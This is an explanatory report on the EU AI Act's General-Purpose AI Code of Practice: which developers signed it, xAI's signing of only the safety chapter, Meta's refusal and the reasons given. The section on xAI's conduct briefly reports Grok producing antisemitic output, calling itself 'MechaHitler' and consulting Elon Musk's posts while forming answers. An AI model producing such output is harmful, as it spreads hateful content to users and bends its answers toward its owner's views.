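Most of the large Western developers agreed to sign the Code between its publication on 10 July 2025 and 1 August, the day before the AI Act's obligations began to apply. xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused to sign any.

### Three weeks of announcements

Mistral said on the day the Code was published that it would sign, Transformer reported. OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to Weatherbed's *Meta snubs the EU’s voluntary AI guidelines*. OpenAI saw the Code as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

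Meta said on 18 July that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. Microsoft was still undecided. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it would probably sign but added "We need to read the documents", according to *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*. Two weeks later Microsoft was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

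Anthropic said on 21 July that it intended to sign. The Code still needed formal approval, as MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted, so the early signatories committed before they knew whether the Code would count as a way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic said the Code's Frameworks "build upon Anthropic’s own Responsible Scaling Policy", which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. This matches the comparison Mowshowitz made the week before and helps explain why Anthropic found the decision easy.

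Anthropic did ask for flexibility. It had revised its policy several times in less than two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards covers. The Code allows such revisions if the company explains them to the AI Office. Anthropic also wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to develop standards for evaluating models. It called the Forum a third party, but Anthropic founded the group with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the Forum's standards come to define the "state of the art" that the Code requires, the leading companies will have set many of the requirements they must meet.

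Google agreed to sign on 30 July, with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final text was better than earlier versions but that the Act and the Code could still slow AI development and use in Europe. It mentioned departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worry about approvals has little basis in the Safety and Security chapter, which does not require companies to wait for the AI Office before releasing a model. The worry about trade secrets is more substantial, since companies depend on the Office to keep their full reports confidential.

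xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July. The Commission published its first list the next day, with 26 companies on it, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

### The list in September 2026

The European Commission keeps the list of signatories on its website and updates it as it confirms signatures. In September 2026, the list had 21 companies with no stated exception, plus xAI, which had one. The table adds Meta and three large Chinese developers that were not on the list.

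| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed, with no stated exception | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; also Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

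An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 companies besides xAI. Eight of them are no longer on it, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures. None of the eight was a major model developer, so the shorter list is weak evidence about support among the companies that the Safety and Security chapter mainly concerns.

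The number of signatories is a poor guide to that chapter's reach. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a company that neither makes nor plans to make a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign it, and the list does not show which of the smaller companies did. The signatures of the few companies at the frontier matter most for safety, and all four companies whose models CSET named as examples of systemic risk have signed the chapter.

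The Chinese developers did not sign, which leaves a larger gap. The Act binds them whenever they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they sign. But the AI Office has less information for checking how they manage risk, since the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Signatories also have a forum that other companies lack, the Signatory Taskforce. They set it up to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. The Code leaves terms such as "similarly safe or safer" open to interpretation, so participants can learn early how the Office interprets them, and perhaps influence the interpretation.

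### Why xAI signed only one chapter

xAI explained its decision in a short post on X, which Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported for Reuters. The company said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the chapter on that subject. It described requirements elsewhere in the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions as clear over-reach.

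xAI's decision to sign only the Safety and Security chapter is unusual, because that chapter contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments and nearly all of the expensive ones. Under the Transparency chapter, a company mostly has to fill in a form and keep it up to date, and the Act requires technical documentation anyway. xAI did not say which requirements would do such damage to innovation, and it is hard to find one in the Transparency chapter that would.

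Its complaint about copyright is easier to understand, because the Copyright chapter turns the Act's general requirement for a policy into specific duties. Google had similar concerns but still signed.

xAI is not bound by the commitments in the two chapters it left out, but it still has the legal duties behind them, from technical documentation to the public summary of training content. The Commission says xAI must demonstrate compliance with those duties by "alternative adequate means". xAI can still use the Code's own documentation form. If it chooses another method, it must persuade the AI Office that the method is adequate and that it followed it.

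### xAI's conduct

The announcement came at the end of a month in which xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and had searched for Elon Musk's posts while working out its answers. xAI had also released Ani, its anime companion. Mowshowitz made these events the main story of *AI #125*, published on 17 July, two weeks before xAI signed. He advised readers not to talk to Ani, though he thought companies could build similar products that were good for users. The British MP Dawn Butler cited Grok's antisemitic output when she called for international legislation, and Mowshowitz suggested that an industry that wants to avoid such calls should "maybe lay off the MechaHitlers".

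Mowshowitz was harsher about xAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had won a contract of the same size, and he thought responsible companies should accept such work. He did not want xAI "anywhere near such a contract", and put the company on the same level as DeepSeek in that respect.

The chapter that xAI signed may not cover these failures. Antisemitic posts and emotional dependence on a chatbot are not among the four specified risks, unless they amount to large-scale manipulation. The Code lists discrimination and mental health among its examples of other risks to consider, but xAI decides whether they are systemic in its models. Its commitments are therefore firmest on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and much looser on the problems that had just put Grok in the news.

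xAI published a new safety policy in August 2025. That autumn, The Information reported, citing company documents, that xAI had then violated the policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, said it was concerning that xAI was breaking the policy "and trying to do so quietly".

xAI's apparent breach of its own policy may not have breached the Code, because the Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and a coding model built for speed may fall outside that class. But the chapter depends on companies writing their own limits and keeping to them, and xAI had apparently broken its own within weeks of signing.

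In the week The Information's report appeared, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, but in the EU, departing from a Framework is not in itself illegal.

### Meta's case

Kaplan objected that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which measures he meant. According to Chatham House, he also warned that this over-reach would "throttle" AI development.

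The objection about scope is partly right, because the Code contains many demands that are absent from the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires a company to evaluate its model, but does not mention independent evaluators, free access for outside researchers after release, a healthy risk culture or a two-day deadline for reporting some incidents. All of these are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

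However, the Act also requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and legislators deliberately left the details to a code. A measure that describes one way to meet a broad duty can be more specific than the law without exceeding it. Outside testing is a good example, since a company's own staff may miss dangers or play them down. Risk culture is further from the Act's wording, so Kaplan's argument is stronger there. Even so, the Code creates no new legal obligations, and a company that considers a measure excessive can try to satisfy the Act in another way.

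His objection about uncertainty also has some basis. The Code does not settle what "state of the art" means or how much risk is acceptable, and following it brings no presumption of conformity. But Meta still faces uncertainty without signing, because the Act's wording is much vaguer and Meta must show that its own methods are adequate. Signatories at least know that the AI Office will focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

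Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* reports that Kaplan also cited a letter in which the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. The letter shows that worries about complexity extended well beyond American technology companies. It is weaker support for refusing the Code, because Mistral signed both the letter and the Code. A company could want the law delayed and still consider the Code the best way to comply with it in the meantime.

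Meta could also have signed only part of the code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that the Commission had already said signatories could opt out of individual chapters, and xAI did so two weeks later. If Meta objected only to the safety measures, it could have accepted the other two chapters. Its complete refusal suggests that it either objected to all three or did not want to make any promises that the AI Office could hold it to, though Kaplan's statement does not make clear which.

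Copyright may have been part of Meta's motive, though Kaplan did not mention it. Music Business Worldwide also described internal messages that reportedly showed Meta staff knew they were training models on illegally obtained content. The Copyright chapter has rules on where crawlers may collect data, a sensitive subject for the company.

### What refusing spares Meta

The Commission says companies that don't sign the Code must demonstrate compliance through other means. Meta does not have to write its Framework or Model Reports in the form the Code prescribes, or give outside researchers access on the Code's terms. It still has all the duties in Article 53 and, for any model with systemic risk, those in Article 55. The AI Office can investigate and fine Meta just as it can any signatory.

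Weatherbed wrote that companies outside the Code could face closer scrutiny. Meta also cannot point to commitments under the Code if the Commission ever sets a fine. But refusing lets Meta choose its own methods and avoid a public list of promises that critics could check against its conduct.

As of September 2026, Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI was still listed for only one chapter. The Commission has set no deadline, so Meta could sign the code, and xAI the remaining chapters, at any time.

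That month, after a meeting with President Trump, Meta and xAI did join Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a different set of promises, the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Meta's published safety framework of July 2025 had not mentioned audits, so this is a real step on paper.

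It also narrows the possible explanations for Meta's refusal to sign the Code, since the company is evidently willing to make voluntary commitments on safety, including on outside checks. The American commitment is only "morally binding", and the headline of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) sums up the main difference from the Code. A company that signs the Code makes its promises to a regulator that can investigate and fine it under the Act.

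### Signatures and published policies

A company's signature is a weak guide to the quality of its published safety policy. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, xAI's policy was much less specific than Anthropic's about who decides on releases and about outside checks, although both companies had signed the same chapter. Even Meta's policy was clearer than xAI's about who decides.

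xAI's result is more telling because the company published its policy after agreeing to sign, and the policy's governance measures still fell well short of the chapter. However, the comparison covers only public documents. A signatory gives its full Framework to the AI Office and may publish much less, so xAI could have promised the Office more than it has made public.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had publicly set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code. Outsiders can test the specific claims in this account, but it is still OpenAI's description of itself. The AI Office is better placed to judge the claims because it can compare them with the Framework and Model Reports that OpenAI has to submit.
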